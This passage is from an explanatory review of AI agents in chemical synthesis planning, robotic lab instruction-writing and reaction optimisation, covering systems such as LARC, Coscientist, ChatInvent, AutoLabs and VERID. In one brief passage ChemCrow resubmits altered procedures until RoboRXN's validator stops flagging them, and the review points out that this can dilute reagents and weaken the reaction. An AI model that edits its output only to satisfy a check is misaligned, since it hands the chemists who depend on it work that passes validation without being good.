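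In a double-blind study for the *Matter* version, 36 chemists made 368 valid evaluations and agreed with Synthegy 71.2% of the time on average, according to *AI helps chemists design molecules step by step*, an article from EPFL, the Swiss university where the team works. Chemists often disagree with one another about routes, so perfect agreement is not a realistic standard. The study measured whether the system's judgement resembles a chemist's, not whether the chosen routes work.

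### Enforcing a constraint during the search

Ranking finished routes helps only if at least one of them is acceptable. A chemist who wants to avoid carcinogens may find that every route on the list uses one. Baker, Adu-Ampratwum and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to the method behind Synthegy in *LARC*, and add that generating many routes is resource-intensive and that the judge relies only on its own knowledge. Their system, LARC, checks reactions during the search.

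At the start, a language model reads the constraint and plans how to check it. It can use a program that predicts whether a molecule is carcinogenic, one that compares molecules with known pyrophoric substances (which ignite in air), and one that identifies a named chemical. During the search, the model applies this plan to individual reactions and scores them from 1 (complete violation) to 5 (complete compliance). LARC adds the scores to the value that an existing planner, MEEA*, uses to decide where to search next:

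V′(m, R) = V(m, R) + λ Σ S(r)

Here V is the planner's estimate of how promising it is to continue from molecule m along the partial route R, S(r) is the score of each reaction r in that route, and λ is the weight given to the constraint. Baker and colleagues rescale V and S to run from 0 to 1 and set λ to 2, so a single fully compliant reaction adds 2 to the sum, while V adds at most 1. Because every compliant reaction adds to the sum, the formula may favour longer routes.

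The test set has 48 tasks, each with one constraint. Baker and colleagues chose targets for which ordinary planning software finds a valid route that breaks the constraint. For comparison, a chemist with over 17 years of experience in planning syntheses did the same tasks with reference databases but without multi-step planning software. The table gives the percentage of successful routes.

| Constraint | Tasks | LARC with Mistral Nemo | LARC with Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Chemist | Best language model alone |
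|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carcinogens | 28 | 82.1 | 64.3 | 85.7 | 25.0 |
| No pyrophoric substances | 12 | 58.3 | 66.7 | 75.0 | 33.3 |
| Avoid a named substance | 8 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 75.0 | 12.5 |

With Mistral Nemo, a small open model, LARC succeeded on 35 of the 48 tasks (72.9%), and the chemist succeeded on 39. LARC was faster. On the carcinogen tasks, it took about 16 minutes per successful route, while the chemist took 70. However, LARC's routes were longer, averaging 6.4 steps against the chemist's 4.8. With only one chemist and so few tasks, a gap of four is not good evidence that either is better.

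The checking tools account for much of LARC's success. Without them, the number of valid routes fell only from 43 to 41, but just 22 obeyed the constraint. The tools also caused some errors because the model could misread their output. Mistral Nemo sometimes treated a similarity of 0.333 to a known pyrophoric substance as a high risk and steered the search away from acceptable routes. LARC's routes were always connected and started from purchasable materials, but they sometimes broke the constraint. The chemist respected the constraint but sometimes missed the target or needed a material that was not for sale.

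LARC addresses reagents that the chemist can't use, while the planner's catalogue addresses those that can't be obtained. A route counts as successful if it is connected, reaches the target, starts from purchasable compounds, contains valid molecules and obeys the constraint. These criteria don't establish that the reactions work, and Baker and colleagues tested none of the routes in a laboratory. They warn that some routes may look valid but be infeasible, in ways that neither software nor chemists easily detect.

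Two of the case studies show why the chemistry outside the stated constraint also matters. In one, LARC and the chemist found nearly the same three-step route, but the chemist added a nitrogen group with ammonia, which would also have attacked an ester elsewhere in the molecule. LARC's reagent was more selective. In the other, LARC needed two steps and the chemist four, because LARC found that a later ingredient was already for sale. The shorter route uses diethylzinc, which catches fire in air. The same target appears in the test set twice, once with a ban on carcinogens and once with a ban on pyrophoric substances, and this route could satisfy only the ban on carcinogens. An agent that enforces one constraint may still choose a reagent that is dangerous in another way, so a laboratory should list every hazard it wants to exclude.

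### Routes that the model writes itself

In both Synthegy and LARC, a specialised model proposes the reactions. Another approach is for the language model to propose them, or even write the whole route, and for other software to check the result. This allows the language model to consider the route as a whole. A single-step model assesses one reaction at a time, and *ReTRACE* (2026) notes that this assessment can't show whether the reaction helps the rest of the route. *Rachel* (2026) says that better single-step models don't necessarily lead to better routes either.

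Language models are bad at writing SMILES, and a slip can turn a good idea into an invented reaction. *Synthelite* (2025) limits this risk by having the model write only a blueprint of the synthesis. A conventional search then fills in the blueprint using templates, which are general rules taken from known reactions. This also makes it easy for a chemist to request a particular strategy or starting material. Synthelite met such requests in up to 95% of cases, a best-case figure that measures whether the route followed the request. A template can match a molecule in which some other group would react first, so this method reduces invented reactions more than it reduces selectivity errors.

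Vinaya Sathyanarayana and colleagues (2025) built DeepRetro, which lets a language model suggest reactions that no template covers. Software checks whether the reactions are chemically valid, and a chemist can correct the route through an interactive display. This suits complicated natural products, for which template-based planners often find no route, but it needs a chemist who can recognise a bad suggestion.

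In *Solvent* (2026), the model writes a complete route, checks its starting materials against an inventory and revises the route if any are missing. ReTRACE similarly looks up whether materials can be bought, and it has fixed code that controls how the model uses chemistry tools. In RetroAgent, a single-step model proposes the reactions, and a language model trained with reinforcement learning decides which branch to explore.

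In Rachel, a general-purpose model builds and revises the route, and a validation gate checks its steps during planning. The paper compares this to AI systems that prove theorems, where a checker confirms each step before the model continues. The comparison is useful but limited, because a proof checker can establish that a step is correct, whereas chemistry software can establish only that a structure is possible, that the atoms balance and that a compound is in a catalogue. No program can yet guarantee that a new reaction will give mainly the intended product, so poor selectivity is the failure most likely to pass all of these checks.

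### Everyday use at AstraZeneca

Most of these systems are research prototypes, but the drug company AstraZeneca has made ChatInvent available to its scientists for designing molecules and planning syntheses (He, Lai and colleagues, 2026, *Democratising real-world drug discovery through agentic AI*). When a chemist asks how to make a set of molecules, ChatInvent sends the question to AiZynthFinder. A second tool, Precedent Finder, looks for similar reactions that chemists have already run, which is a practical check on reactions the system may have made up.

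The errors the team lists have more to do with passing information around than with chemical strategy. Early versions of the agent tried to solve chemistry problems themselves instead of calling a tool. The developers fixed this with strict instructions, some in capital letters. The agent also altered file paths and left out required settings.

A more serious error appeared when the team replaced the single agent with a supervisor that assigns work to specialised agents for design, synthesis and other tasks. The supervisor sometimes cut off the end of a long SMILES string. The planner may then return an error, but if the shortened string is still valid, it will plan a workable synthesis of the wrong molecule. He and colleagues solved this by letting some agents read the user's request directly. Ordinary code could also check that the structure reaching the planner matches the one the user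 entered.

The team compared the two designs on 33 typical questions, asking each three times. The version with a supervisor was faster, used less text and fully completed more of the tasks. It also made more faulty tool calls, most of which it corrected itself, and a slightly larger share of its call sequences were wrong. The tests measured whether the agent used the right tools in the right order, not whether its suggested routes work, and He and colleagues report no laboratory results or figures on how often chemists use the system.

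ChatInvent moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 and then to GPT-4o. Its team reports that each change took at least a week of rewriting prompts and testing, because a new model can respond very differently to the same instructions. Some old errors disappeared with the newer models. The team used its 33 questions to check whether a change had broken anything that used to work. A laboratory that plans to rely on an agent would benefit from writing a similar set before its first upgrade.

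## Turning a plan into instructions for laboratory equipment

A chemist can work from a route that gives only reagents, a solvent and a temperature, but instructions for a robot must also specify which well holds each reagent, how many microlitres to move, how deep to lower the pipette and the software command for each action. Agents can write these instructions, and software can catch many of their mistakes before the robot runs them. The mistakes that remain are often physical problems, such as a bubble in a sample, that can't be found by reading the code.

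### Coscientist's four commands

Coscientist's main component is a GPT-4 model called the Planner. Boiko and colleagues gave it four commands:

- GOOGLE passes a question to the web-search module.
- PYTHON runs calculations in an isolated container, so faulty code can't harm the user's computer.
- DOCUMENTATION finds and summarises the relevant parts of an equipment manual.
- EXPERIMENT runs code on the equipment or gives a person a procedure to follow.

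These commands are the tool calls in Coscientist's agent loop. When code fails, the Planner reads the error and can rewrite the code.

The DOCUMENTATION command lets the Planner use equipment that was not in GPT-4's training data. Most of the experiments used the OT-2, a pipetting robot from Opentrons, with an attachment that heats and shakes a plate. Opentrons released this heater-shaker after the cutoff for GPT-4's training data.

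The team put the manual's "Getting Started" page in the Planner's prompt and made the other pages searchable. An OpenAI model called ada converted each section into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that sections with similar meanings have similar vectors. When the Planner sends a query, ada converts that too, and the program retrieves the sections with the closest vectors. Unlike a keyword search, this method can match "warm the plate and mix it" to a section about the heater-shaker even if the two share no words. However, it always returns the closest sections, even if none contains the answer.

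Emerald Cloud Lab, the cloud laboratory in these tests, was a harder case because it has its own programming language, which GPT-4 had not learned. The documentation module first picked the right function from a guide to all the available experiments. A separate GPT-4 model then condensed that function's documentation for the Planner. The module could also search a catalogue of 1,110 samples for stock solutions.

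### The Suzuki and Sonogashira couplings

In their main test, Boiko and colleagues asked the agent to run two palladium-catalysed couplings. The Suzuki coupling joins a boronic acid to an aryl halide, a ring-shaped molecule carrying an atom such as bromine or iodine. The Sonogashira coupling joins an aryl halide to an alkyne, a molecule with a carbon–carbon triple bond. The researchers filled one plate with a boronic acid, an alkyne, several aryl halides, two catalysts, two bases and a solvent, and put an empty plate on the heater-shaker.

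Coscientist looked up the reactions online, and about half of the pages it retrieved were from Wikipedia. When it then chose reagents, it never made the basic mistake of using the boronic acid in the Sonogashira coupling, but its other choices varied between runs. For example, it picked bromobenzene more often for the Suzuki coupling than for the Sonogashira.

Coscientist next calculated the volumes and wrote a Python program for the robot. The program called a heater-shaker method by the wrong name, so Coscientist searched the manual, found the right name and corrected the program, which then ran successfully. This kind of mistake is easy to catch because Python stops with an error when a method doesn't exist. If Coscientist had miscalculated a volume, the robot would probably have pipetted the wrong amount without raising an error.

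The team separated each mixture by gas chromatography and identified its parts by mass spectrometry. A signal at 9.53 minutes matched biphenyl, the expected Suzuki product, and one at 12.92 minutes matched the Sonogashira product. These matches show that both products formed, but not in what yield. Writing working code for an unfamiliar device was more impressive than the chemistry, which was not very demanding because the couplings are textbook reactions and the plate held few reagents.

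People moved the plates, and in a separate test they also helped with the reasoning. Three wells of a plate held red, yellow and blue liquid, and Coscientist had to identify the colour in each. It took small samples, requested the absorption spectrum of each one and wrote code to find the peaks. It got the right answer, but only when prompted to think through how different colours absorb light, which is a large hint because the solution depends on that reasoning.

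### When valid instructions are not enough

At Emerald Cloud Lab, Coscientist wrote code to analyse a caffeine sample by high-performance liquid chromatography (HPLC), which pumps a dissolved sample through a column that separates its components. The laboratory's software filled in details such as the column and solvents. The code was valid and ran, but the results showed that the instrument had injected an air bubble along with the sample. Checking the code would not have prevented this. Boiko and colleagues conclude that cloud laboratories need automated quality control.

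RoboRXN, the IBM robot platform that ChemCrow uses, checks instructions before running them. It rejects faulty ones with a message such as "not enough solvent" or "invalid purify action". Normally a person would have to correct the procedure, but Bran and colleagues instead let ChemCrow read the message and resubmit a changed procedure until the platform finds no more errors.

A procedure that passes this check can be run on the robot, but the reaction may still be a poor one. The DEET procedure passed despite its probably mediocre yield. A repair can also make the chemistry worse. Adding solvent meets the platform's requirements, but it dilutes the reagents, which slows most reactions between two molecules. The check doesn't detect this, so an agent that keeps editing only until the errors disappear can miss it. A chemist should therefore compare the accepted procedure with the original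 draft.

### AutoLabs and its tests of separate components

It is hard to tell from a successful experiment which parts of an agent were necessary, so in *AutoLabs*, Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues (2025) tested 20 versions of the same system. AutoLabs writes procedures for the Big Kahuna, a large liquid-handling robot. A supervisor assigns work to five agents, which interpret the request, calculate amounts, arrange the vials, add steps such as heating, and write the final procedure. Another agent checks the result.

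Ordinary code then converts the procedure into the robot's file format. Panapitiya and colleagues found that fixed rules did this perfectly, while a language model might make mistakes and would cost more to run on such long files.

The five test requests ranged from eight calibration samples to a set of timed reactions across several plates. Each version attempted each request ten times without human help. If the agent asked a question, it received a scripted reply telling it to use its best judgment.

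The team scored each result against procedures written by people, using two main measures. The step score, known as F1, is 1 if the procedure contains all the right steps and no others. The amount error is the typical error in the quantity of a chemical in a vial, divided by the range of the correct quantities, so 0.03 means an error of 3% of that range.

| Change to the system | Amount error | Step score |
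|---|---|---|
| Reasoning model (o3-mini) instead of GPT-4o, single agent | Down 75% | Smaller gain |
| Reasoning model instead of GPT-4o, several agents | Down 83% | Smaller gain |
| Reasoning model for every agent, not just the one that interprets the request | Down from 0.09 to 0.03 | Down from 0.86 to 0.80 |
| Open-ended self-check | Down 37% for a single GPT-4o agent, over 50% for the others | Smaller gain than with a checklist |

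A request for battery electrolytes containing up to 1% ethylene carbonate shows why reasoning mattered so much. The robot would dispense the ethylene carbonate as a 1% solution. To get 0.4% in a 500-microlitre sample, it has to add 200 microlitres of the solution, which contain 2 microlitres of ethylene carbonate. The models without reasoning treated the solution as pure. A robot following that logic would add only 2 microlitres of the solution, a hundredth of the right amount. Current models reason by default, so this mistake is probably much rarer now.

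Using the reasoning model throughout lowered the step score because the model tended to split the addition of water into several steps, against its instructions. The unnecessary steps don't change what ends up in the vial, so the more accurate amounts are worth the extra time.

Tools didn't always help. AutoLabs has a calculator that works out the concentration of a solution from its name. For a reaction using 28% ammonia, the agent entered "ammonia" without the percentage, so the calculator returned the wrong concentration. Like a miscalculated volume, this error produces a procedure that runs normally but gives the wrong result.

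Some steps were missing because the prompt didn't specify suitable ranges for settings such as shaking speed. When the team gave one version of AutoLabs three similar past experiments to consult, its step scores on the four harder requests rose by 4% to 12%. A laboratory with a good archive of old procedures could easily do the same.

The open-ended self-check always used a reasoning model, which may explain much of its benefit. *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols* (2026) instead uses a different company's model to do the checking. In its robot demonstrations, GPT-5 converted a written protocol into structured steps and Claude Sonnet 4.6 approved them. This is sensible because two different models are less likely to miss the same error, although they still can.

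Scores on chemistry questions are a poor substitute for tests like these. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, a 2026 review, cites a 2025 evaluation in which models that answered such questions well were not reliably good at laboratory work.

### VERID

Whether an instruction will work often depends on the state of the bench. A line of code that worked earlier may fail because a well is now empty or a plate has a lid on. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) describes VERID, a system from Google that tracks the state of the bench.

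VERID maintains a digital twin, a software model of the bench, and updates it as the robot works. The twin records where every item is, the volume and height of the liquid in each well, and which pipette tips are left. An agent can query the twin and then submit a block of commands, such as one series of dilutions. VERID runs the block on a copy of the twin, skipping any waiting time. It rejects the block if, for example, a tip would hit something, draw air from an empty well or make a well overflow. It repeats the check against the current state of the bench just before the robot starts.

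In one test, an agent had to bring four food dyes to specified concentrations. It planned to lower eight pipette tips into a trough at once, but VERID rejected this because the tips span at least 72.0 mm and the trough is 71.2 mm long. The agent decided to mix the dye with seven tips and leave the eighth outside the trough. VERID accepted the new plan and the robot carried it out.

The eighth channel then appeared to deliver 28–47% less dye than the others. To find out why, the agent repeated the mixing with the first tip left out instead of the eighth, and the shortfall moved to the first channel. The dry tip had delivered the right amount. Mixing had coated the inside of the other seven tips with dye, so each one added about 4.9 microlitres too much to a 12-microlitre transfer. The change that satisfied the simulation had therefore made the channels differ, and the simulation didn't model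 the film of dye responsible.

VERID also missed a problem with a serial dilution in which each step should have halved the concentration. For three of the four dyes, each step reduced the concentration by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.5. The agent suspected poor mixing. A human operator watched the video and saw that dense dye was collecting at the bottom of the wells, where the tips picked it up again, and that some tips were pressed against the bottom and partly blocked. The agent raised the tips by 1.5 mm and mixed the liquid from bottom to top, which increased the factor to between 1.92 and 1.99.

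In a third test, the agent, based on a preview version of Google's Gemini 4, had to work out the proportions of two dyes in mixtures from camera images, without supervision. It inferred from disagreements between repeated measurements that drawing liquid from nearly empty wells had introduced air bubbles. It also worked out how the camera distorted the colours. This goes far beyond Coscientist's colour test, in which the wells held unmixed colours and the agent needed a hint.

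Delley and colleagues also had the agent write notes on what it had learned for use in a later attempt. With these notes, the average error fell from 307 to 58 on their scale. However, a version that could plan only one round of experiments did slightly worse with notes from its own earlier attempt (an error of 162, compared with 142 without them). There were few runs, and some mixtures are much harder to identify than others, so it isn't clear how much the notes helped.

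All three tests used food colouring and water, which are cheap and easy to measure. The tests therefore provide little evidence about liquids that foam, stick or evaporate, and none about whether VERID's rules would stop a dangerous mixture. Google has also tried its agents on biological molecules. According to Zhang's *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's blog post, the system initially identified what seemed to be a better molecule for recognising myoglobin, a muscle protein, but control samples showed that the molecule did not recognise it. Scientists still check the plans and supervise the robot, according to the report.

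### The self-building laboratory in Toronto

Specialists usually have to write the software for each new instrument and rewrite it when the laboratory changes. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), a group led from the University of Toronto, want agents to do this work. *Self-Building Labs* describes their system, which is based on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The user supplies a scientific goal, photographs of the laboratory, device details and any existing software interfaces. The agent finds or builds a 3D model of each instrument, arranges the models into a digital twin of the laboratory, and corrects their positions using a camera on a robot arm.

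The main demonstration was the synthesis of cadmium sulfide quantum dots, tiny crystals that glow under ultraviolet light. The experiment covered 48 combinations of acidity and ingredient ratios on one 96-well plate. The agent wrote a 236-command program for an OT-2 robot and tested it in a simulator that matched the robot's software version.

The agent then recorded the program's hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the file, and the robot's control software was set to reject any altered version. This prevents the robot from running a program that differs from the one that passed the test, which can happen when a program is edited repeatedly. During the run, the agent recorded the equipment's state before each command and confirmed afterwards that nothing was still moving.

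A robot arm carried the plate to a sealing machine and then to an optical reader, in 19 stages. In Coscientist's experiments, people had moved the plates. In this experiment, people prepared the solutions, filled the starting plate and approved the plan. After eight hours at 60 °C, some of the most alkaline wells glowed most strongly. Bai and colleagues say the spectra are consistent with growing quantum dots. The dots were already known, so the experiment tested the equipment and its instructions, not the agent's ability to discover a material.

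The digital twin was accurate enough for the arm to carry a plate across the room, but the arm needed a force sensor to fit the plate into a tight holder. Having the model reason through every movement was too slow for chemistry, so once a sequence worked repeatedly, the agent turned it into an ordinary script with its own sensor checks. After that, the model was used only if something unexpected happened.

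Missing information was a harder problem. Some devices failed without returning an error, so the agent couldn't tell whether an action had worked. On another platform, which pumps chemicals through tubing, the cameras couldn't show how far to lower a needle, so an operator had to help. Using sensors in the tubing, the agent built a model that predicted the liquid's arrival time to within 1.4 seconds on journeys of 5 to 10 minutes, though these trials used plain solvent with the reaction lamp off.

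The physical demonstrations all started with equipment that people had installed, so the name "self-building" overstates what they achieved. The agent made only one piece of hardware, a 3D-printed vial holder, which it designed and a robot arm fitted. The more ambitious examples, including robots that carry samples between floors, were simulated.

### Free code, a fixed menu or simulation first

People who connect an agent to equipment have to decide how freely it can write instructions. Coscientist could write any Python code. This freedom is the quickest way to get an agent using an unfamiliar device, because people only have to prepare the manual. It also leaves the most room for error, because any valid Python program can reach the robot.

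A fixed menu limits the agent to actions that people have defined in advance. The simulated biology laboratory in *Words to World* (2026), a test of language models in interactive environments, uses such a menu. The model picks one operation at a time, and the program checks the volume, the state of the pipette tip, the risk of contamination and the order of the devices before running it. If the outcome is uncertain, the model must look again before retrying.

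*La Agente Óptima* (2026) applies similar limits to a self-driving laboratory. Its software takes the permitted range of each setting from the experiment's definition and won't start until a technician has finished setting up. If the same fault occurs twice in a row, it stops and calls a person. Limits like these make many errors impossible, but someone has to specify everything the agent is allowed to do, and it can't do an experiment that needs anything else.

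Simulation allows more freedom than a menu and catches problems that depend on the state of the bench. It takes more work to set up, and it covers only what its builders thought to model. It is most useful for long experiments and scarce samples, where a failed run wastes a lot of time or material that is hard to replace.

These approaches work well together. For a new experiment, an agent can write free-form code, test it in simulation and then freeze the version that passes, as the Toronto system did. If the laboratory will repeat the experiment often, the tested steps are worth turning into a menu.

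Laboratories still need to watch the equipment and check the results. *LabRobFail* (2026) trained models to recognise robot failures, and using one as a live supervisor raised the robots' success rate by 4 to 16 percentage points. Repeating a measurement can expose occasional faults, such as the bubble in Coscientist's caffeine sample, but not faults that affect every repeat in the same way, such as Google's badly mixed dyes. To catch those, a laboratory can include a few wells that a person has filled with known concentrations, and stop the run if their readings are wrong.

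## Choosing the next experiment

A robot can run a reaction exactly as instructed and still get a poor yield. To improve the yield, chemists change a condition, such as the solvent or catalyst, measure the new yield and use it to decide what to change next. An agent can make these decisions too. Each try uses time and material, so the aim is to find good conditions in as few tries as possible.

Laboratories can already choose experiments with a statistical method, Bayesian optimisation, so an agent is worth using only if it finds better conditions or takes less effort to set up. An agent's language model may choose good conditions because it draws on published work about similar reactions or because it learns from the yields it receives. The difference matters for a reaction unlike any in the literature, because published work won't help much there.

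### How the loop works

Suppose a chemist can choose among 3 bases, 4 ligands (molecules that attach to a metal catalyst and tune its behaviour) and 24 additives. That makes 288 combinations, too many to test by hand.

Bayesian optimisation starts with a few combinations, often random ones, and fits a statistical model to their yields. This is usually a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar conditions give similar yields. For each untested combination, the model predicts a yield and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. A formula called an acquisition function turns these two numbers into a score. The laboratory runs the combination with the highest score, adds the result to the data and repeats the process.

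One common formula scores each experiment by adding the uncertainty to the prediction. If one combination of conditions has a predicted yield of 60%, give or take 5, and another 50%, give or take 20, their scores are 65 and 70. The laboratory runs the second, which has the lower predicted yield but could turn out much better. Statisticians call this exploration, and they call choosing the highest prediction exploitation. Exploration alone wastes experiments on bad conditions, but a method that never explores can get stuck on mediocre ones.

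An agent can choose the next experiment without these calculations. The surrounding program lists the earlier conditions and yields in the prompt, and the language model proposes the next conditions to try. This approach has no explicit measure of uncertainty but, unlike most Bayesian optimisation, it starts with some knowledge of chemistry.

This knowledge is most useful when the choices are categories, such as solvents, instead of numbers, such as temperatures. A Gaussian process can easily treat 60 °C as closer to 65 °C than to 100 °C. But if the program gives each solvent its own label, every solvent is equally different from every other. Chemists can describe each solvent by its calculated properties instead, but choosing the right properties takes expertise. A language model's training text usually includes the information that tetrahydrofuran and dioxane behave alike.

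### Normalised advantage

A yield of 73% is excellent for some reactions and disappointing for others. To compare them, Boiko and colleagues used a measure called normalised advantage:

normalised advantage = (yield − average yield) ÷ (maximum yield − average yield)

If the average over all combinations is 40%, the maximum is 95% and the agent obtains 73%, the normalised advantage is (73 − 40) ÷ (95 − 40), or 0.6. The best combination scores 1, an average one scores 0, and a below-average one has a negative score. Because the formula uses the average and the maximum, researchers can apply it only when someone has already measured all the combinations.

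A second version, normalised maximum advantage, uses the best result so far. If the agent's first three yields are 30%, 73% and 51%, the normalised advantages are −0.18, 0.6 and 0.2, while the normalised maximum advantages are −0.18, 0.6 and 0.6. Chemists usually care more about the second version because they can keep the best conditions they have found.

But the second version can make a poor method look good. Random choices have an average normalised advantage of zero, but their best result so far keeps improving. On average, the best of 20 random picks beats about 95% of all combinations, so an agent's best result after 20 tries means little without that comparison.

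### Coscientist's optimisation test

Boiko and colleagues tested whether Coscientist could improve a reaction's yield, using two published datasets instead of running new reactions. One covers Suzuki couplings, and the other covers Buchwald–Hartwig couplings, which join a nitrogen-containing molecule to an aryl halide. Chemists had already measured the yield for every combination of conditions in each dataset, so the program looked up the yield whenever the model proposed conditions.

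The model had 20 tries, enough to test 5.2% of the combinations in the Suzuki set and 6.9% in the other. Each time, it had to comment on the previous result and give a chemical reason for its next choice. The only hard rule was that it answer in JSON, a text format that programs can read.

On the Suzuki set, the team compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5, and a version of GPT-4 whose prompt also contained ten yields from random combinations. The ten yields prevented the poor first guesses that GPT-4 sometimes made without them. But both GPT-4 versions eventually reached the same best result, so the extra data helped only at the start. GPT-3.5 broke the format so often that it produced too few data points to judge its chemistry.

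GPT-4's normalised advantage rose over the 20 tries. Both GPT-4 versions scored higher than Bayesian optimisation on both measures. On the Buchwald–Hartwig set, GPT-4 did about equally well with compound names and with SMILES.

Boiko and colleagues say it is unclear whether GPT-4's training data contained information from these datasets, but they argue that GPT-4's first guesses would have been better if it had. This is a reasonable argument that GPT-4 had not memorised the yields. It does less to rule out that the training data described which ligands and bases worked well, since both datasets date from 2018 and other researchers had discussed them for years.

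They also have doubts about the comparison with Bayesian optimisation, whose normalised advantage stayed around zero throughout. They suggest that it may have been exploring more than GPT-4, which would make the best result so far a fairer measure, but GPT-4 was ahead on that too. After 20 tries, the optimiser's choices were still no better than average, so it had hardly begun to use what it had learned. Changing the number of starting samples didn't help. GPT-4 clearly did better, but the baseline was weak, either because 20 tries were too few for this version of the method or because its settings didn't suit the problem.

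### A larger comparison from the same group

Members of the Coscientist team repeated the comparison with newer models and six published datasets, including both of Coscientist's (MacKnight, Regio and colleagues, 2025, *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers*). They compared language models with random sampling and with Bayesian optimisation, which they ran with three acquisition functions and two ways of describing the chemicals.

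The strongest language models matched or beat Bayesian optimisation on all five datasets with a single goal. Their lead was largest when there were many choices to make and fewer than 5% of the combinations worked well. Knowing which conditions are hopeless is a big advantage in such cases, because random search does badly. Twenty random tries will find at least one good combination about 64% of the time if 5% of combinations are good, but only about 18% of the time if 1% are.

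Bayesian optimisation performed best on the sixth dataset. The reaction in this dataset attaches a ring to a sulfonamide, a molecule with a nitrogen bonded to a sulfur group, but it can also attach a second ring. The methods had to maximise the product with one added ring while minimising the product with two.

MacKnight and colleagues also used Shannon entropy to measure how varied each method's choices were. With four solvents available, an optimiser that always picks the same one has an entropy of zero, and one that uses all four equally often has the maximum of 2 bits. The language models tried more varied conditions than Bayesian optimisation on every dataset and still got results at least as good on the five single-goal sets, presumably because most of the conditions they tried were chemically sensible.

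These results are better evidence than Coscientist's because they cover more reactions and give Bayesian optimisation several chances to do well. But the datasets let a method choose the starting materials as well as the reaction conditions. In the Suzuki set, for example, it can pick from four molecules on one side of the coupling and three on the other, along with the bases, ligands and solvents. It can therefore get a high yield by picking molecules that react easily. A chemist who needs a particular product can't do that, so the language models' advantage may be smaller in practice.

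The datasets were also already published, so the models' training data may have included information about them. Gomes and MacKnight themselves recommend testing models on information that appeared after the models were trained, as Smith (2025) reports in *Team Provides a Roadmap for Large Language Models in Chemical Research*. For optimisation, that means running new reactions or using a company's unreleased results.

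MacKnight and colleagues recommend language models for problems with many categories and a small budget, and Bayesian optimisation for numerical settings, several goals at once and unfamiliar chemistry. A laboratory can also use both, with a language model suggesting the first few experiments and Bayesian optimisation taking over once there are enough results to fit.

### Replacing real results with random ones

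An agent that chooses good experiments may still be ignoring the results of earlier ones. Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, checked for this by running an agent normally and then again with the results shuffled, so that each candidate had another candidate's result. An agent that learns from its experiments should do worse with shuffled results.

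The tasks involved genes and molecular properties, not reaction yields. In the shuffling test, the agent picked 128 genes in each of five rounds, looking for those that change a cell's behaviour when switched off. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the model, it found an average of 53 such genes per dataset using real results and 54 using shuffled ones. Random picks would have found about 31. The agent's advantage over random picking therefore came from the model's knowledge of biology, not from the experimental results. Shuffling made similarly little difference with two small open models.

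Gupta and colleagues also conclude that classical statistical methods consistently beat language-model agents. Their gene results support this for the small open models on most datasets. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet found more genes than either classical method on three of the five datasets, regardless of which small model supplied the gene descriptions those methods used. Claude did this without learning from its results, so a method that combined its knowledge with proper updating on results might do better than both approaches.

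Gupta and colleagues built one such combination. The language model names five promising candidates, and ordinary code fills the rest of the batch with the untested candidates most similar to them. This matched or beat the classical methods across their tests.

Coscientist's normalised advantage rose during its test, which is some evidence that GPT-4 used the yields. A model relying only on what it already knew would probably try its best ideas first and then get worse. The test did not include a run with shuffled yields, which would have settled the question.

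Newer models do seem to learn from results, at least in some tasks. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) repeated the check on gene experiments by hiding which of the chosen genes had worked, and every language model it tested did worse without this information. A smaller model trained specifically to learn from such results did better than the language models. Gupta and colleagues' finding therefore no longer holds for language models in general, but their check is still worth running.

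*FGSS-BO*, from late 2026, describes an optimiser in which a language model maintains hypotheses about what works. When the researchers shuffled only the results used to update these hypotheses, the search found good conditions slightly sooner but ended with a slightly worse best result. Neither difference was statistically significant. The part of the system that predicts results still received the real ones, so it may have done most of the learning.

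*Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026) compared ways of choosing which protein variants to test, across 36 sets of measurements. The score for recovering good variants was 0.391 when Claude Opus 5 adjusted the search after each round and 0.349 when nothing adjusted it. Three fixed rules that used no language model scored between 0.380 and 0.384, so most of the improvement did not require the model.

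A laboratory can run the same kind of check on its own agent by replaying an old set of experiments with the yields shuffled. If the agent does as well as it does with the real yields, it is supplying first guesses, and the laboratory should leave the later choices to a statistical method.

### The OpenAI and Molecule.one project

Optimisation tests give a model a fixed list of conditions to choose from. OpenAI's *A near-autonomous AI chemist improves a challenging reaction in medicinal chemistry* (June 2026) describes a project in which GPT-5.4 also had to work out which conditions were worth listing. It worked with Maria, a chemistry agent that the company Molecule.one has connected to its automated laboratory. OpenAI calls the project near-autonomous, meaning that the system proposed the main ideas while people selected, corrected and confirmed them.

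The goal was to improve the Chan–Lam coupling, in which a copper catalyst joins a boronic acid to a nitrogen atom in another molecule. Drug makers like this reaction because it runs at mild temperatures and in air. It works badly with primary sulfonamides, which are common in medicines, because their nitrogen reacts weakly. Meanwhile, the boronic acid breaks down, mostly by losing its boron and turning into a phenol.

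GPT-5.4 generated and ranked thousands of research proposals. Chemists reviewed the highest-ranked few and chose four to test. The one OpenAI has described in detail, OAI-M1-03, was to add mild oxidants such as TEMPO, a stable compound that chemists often use in other oxidation reactions. The catalyst needs an oxidant to restore its copper after each cycle, and chemists normally use oxygen from the air.

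OpenAI's *Rewritten Chain of Thought for the Production of the OAI-M1-03 Research Proposal*, an edited summary of GPT-5.4's reasoning in three phases, shows that the model reached this idea indirectly. It began with environmentally friendly solvents, moved on to boric acid as an additive and then switched to primary sulfonamides, which it had earlier set aside because they might make the products hard to identify. After the first phase, the chemists asked it to keep these starting materials and explore different conditions. It then considered ligands and oxidants, and included TEMPO in one of ten proposed conditions as "an uncertain mechanistic probe", expecting it to help explain the reaction but not necessarily improve it.

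Jastrzębski (2026), who led the project at Molecule.one, writes in *The future of autonomous science may be both human-like and machine-like* that the model would probably have given TEMPO a low priority and missed the discovery if fewer experiments had been available. The laboratory's capacity therefore mattered as much as the idea.

### Two rounds and 10,080 reactions

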